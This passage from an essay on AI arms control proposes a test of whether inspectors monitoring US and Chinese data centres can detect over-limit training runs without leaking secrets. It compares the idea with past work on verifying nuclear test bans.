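An experiment could settle part of the argument between Harack and Daley. The United States and China could each prepare a sensitive data centre, install the monitoring equipment and invite an independent team to test the system over several rounds. In every round, the hosts would hide an invented secret in the training data, such as the code name of a nonexistent weapon, and in some rounds they would also secretly carry out a training run above the agreed limit. The team would receive everything that inspectors receive, along with satellite images and other public information. It would then try to identify which rounds contained a violation and what each secret was.

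The organisers would count missed violations, false alarms and leaked secrets. Even if the team failed to find the secret in 30 rounds, the true chance of a leak could still be about 10 per cent per round. Ruling out a 1 per cent chance would take about 300 rounds, most of which would have to be held at a copy of the site. The last few should be held at a working military site, because a copy may lack the old cables, hurried repairs and careless staff that let secrets out.

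Daley proposes similar tests, with agreed assumptions about the attackers, disclosed funding and independent replication. A panel that both sides trusted could keep the methods secret and publish the results with their margins of error. He cites the Group of Scientific Experts as an encouraging precedent. It tested ways to detect nuclear explosions long before governments agreed on the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. That work took two decades, so he suggests short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially, before governments have fixed their positions.

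Defence ministries would lose their best technical reason for refusing inspectors if the team consistently found the violations but not the secrets, and they would be right to refuse that equipment if the team found both. A mixed result is more likely, with perhaps one violation in twenty missed and an occasional secret leaked. Washington and Beijing would then have to decide whether those risks were acceptable, much as Washington and Moscow had to judge in 1963 how many nuclear inspections a year were enough.
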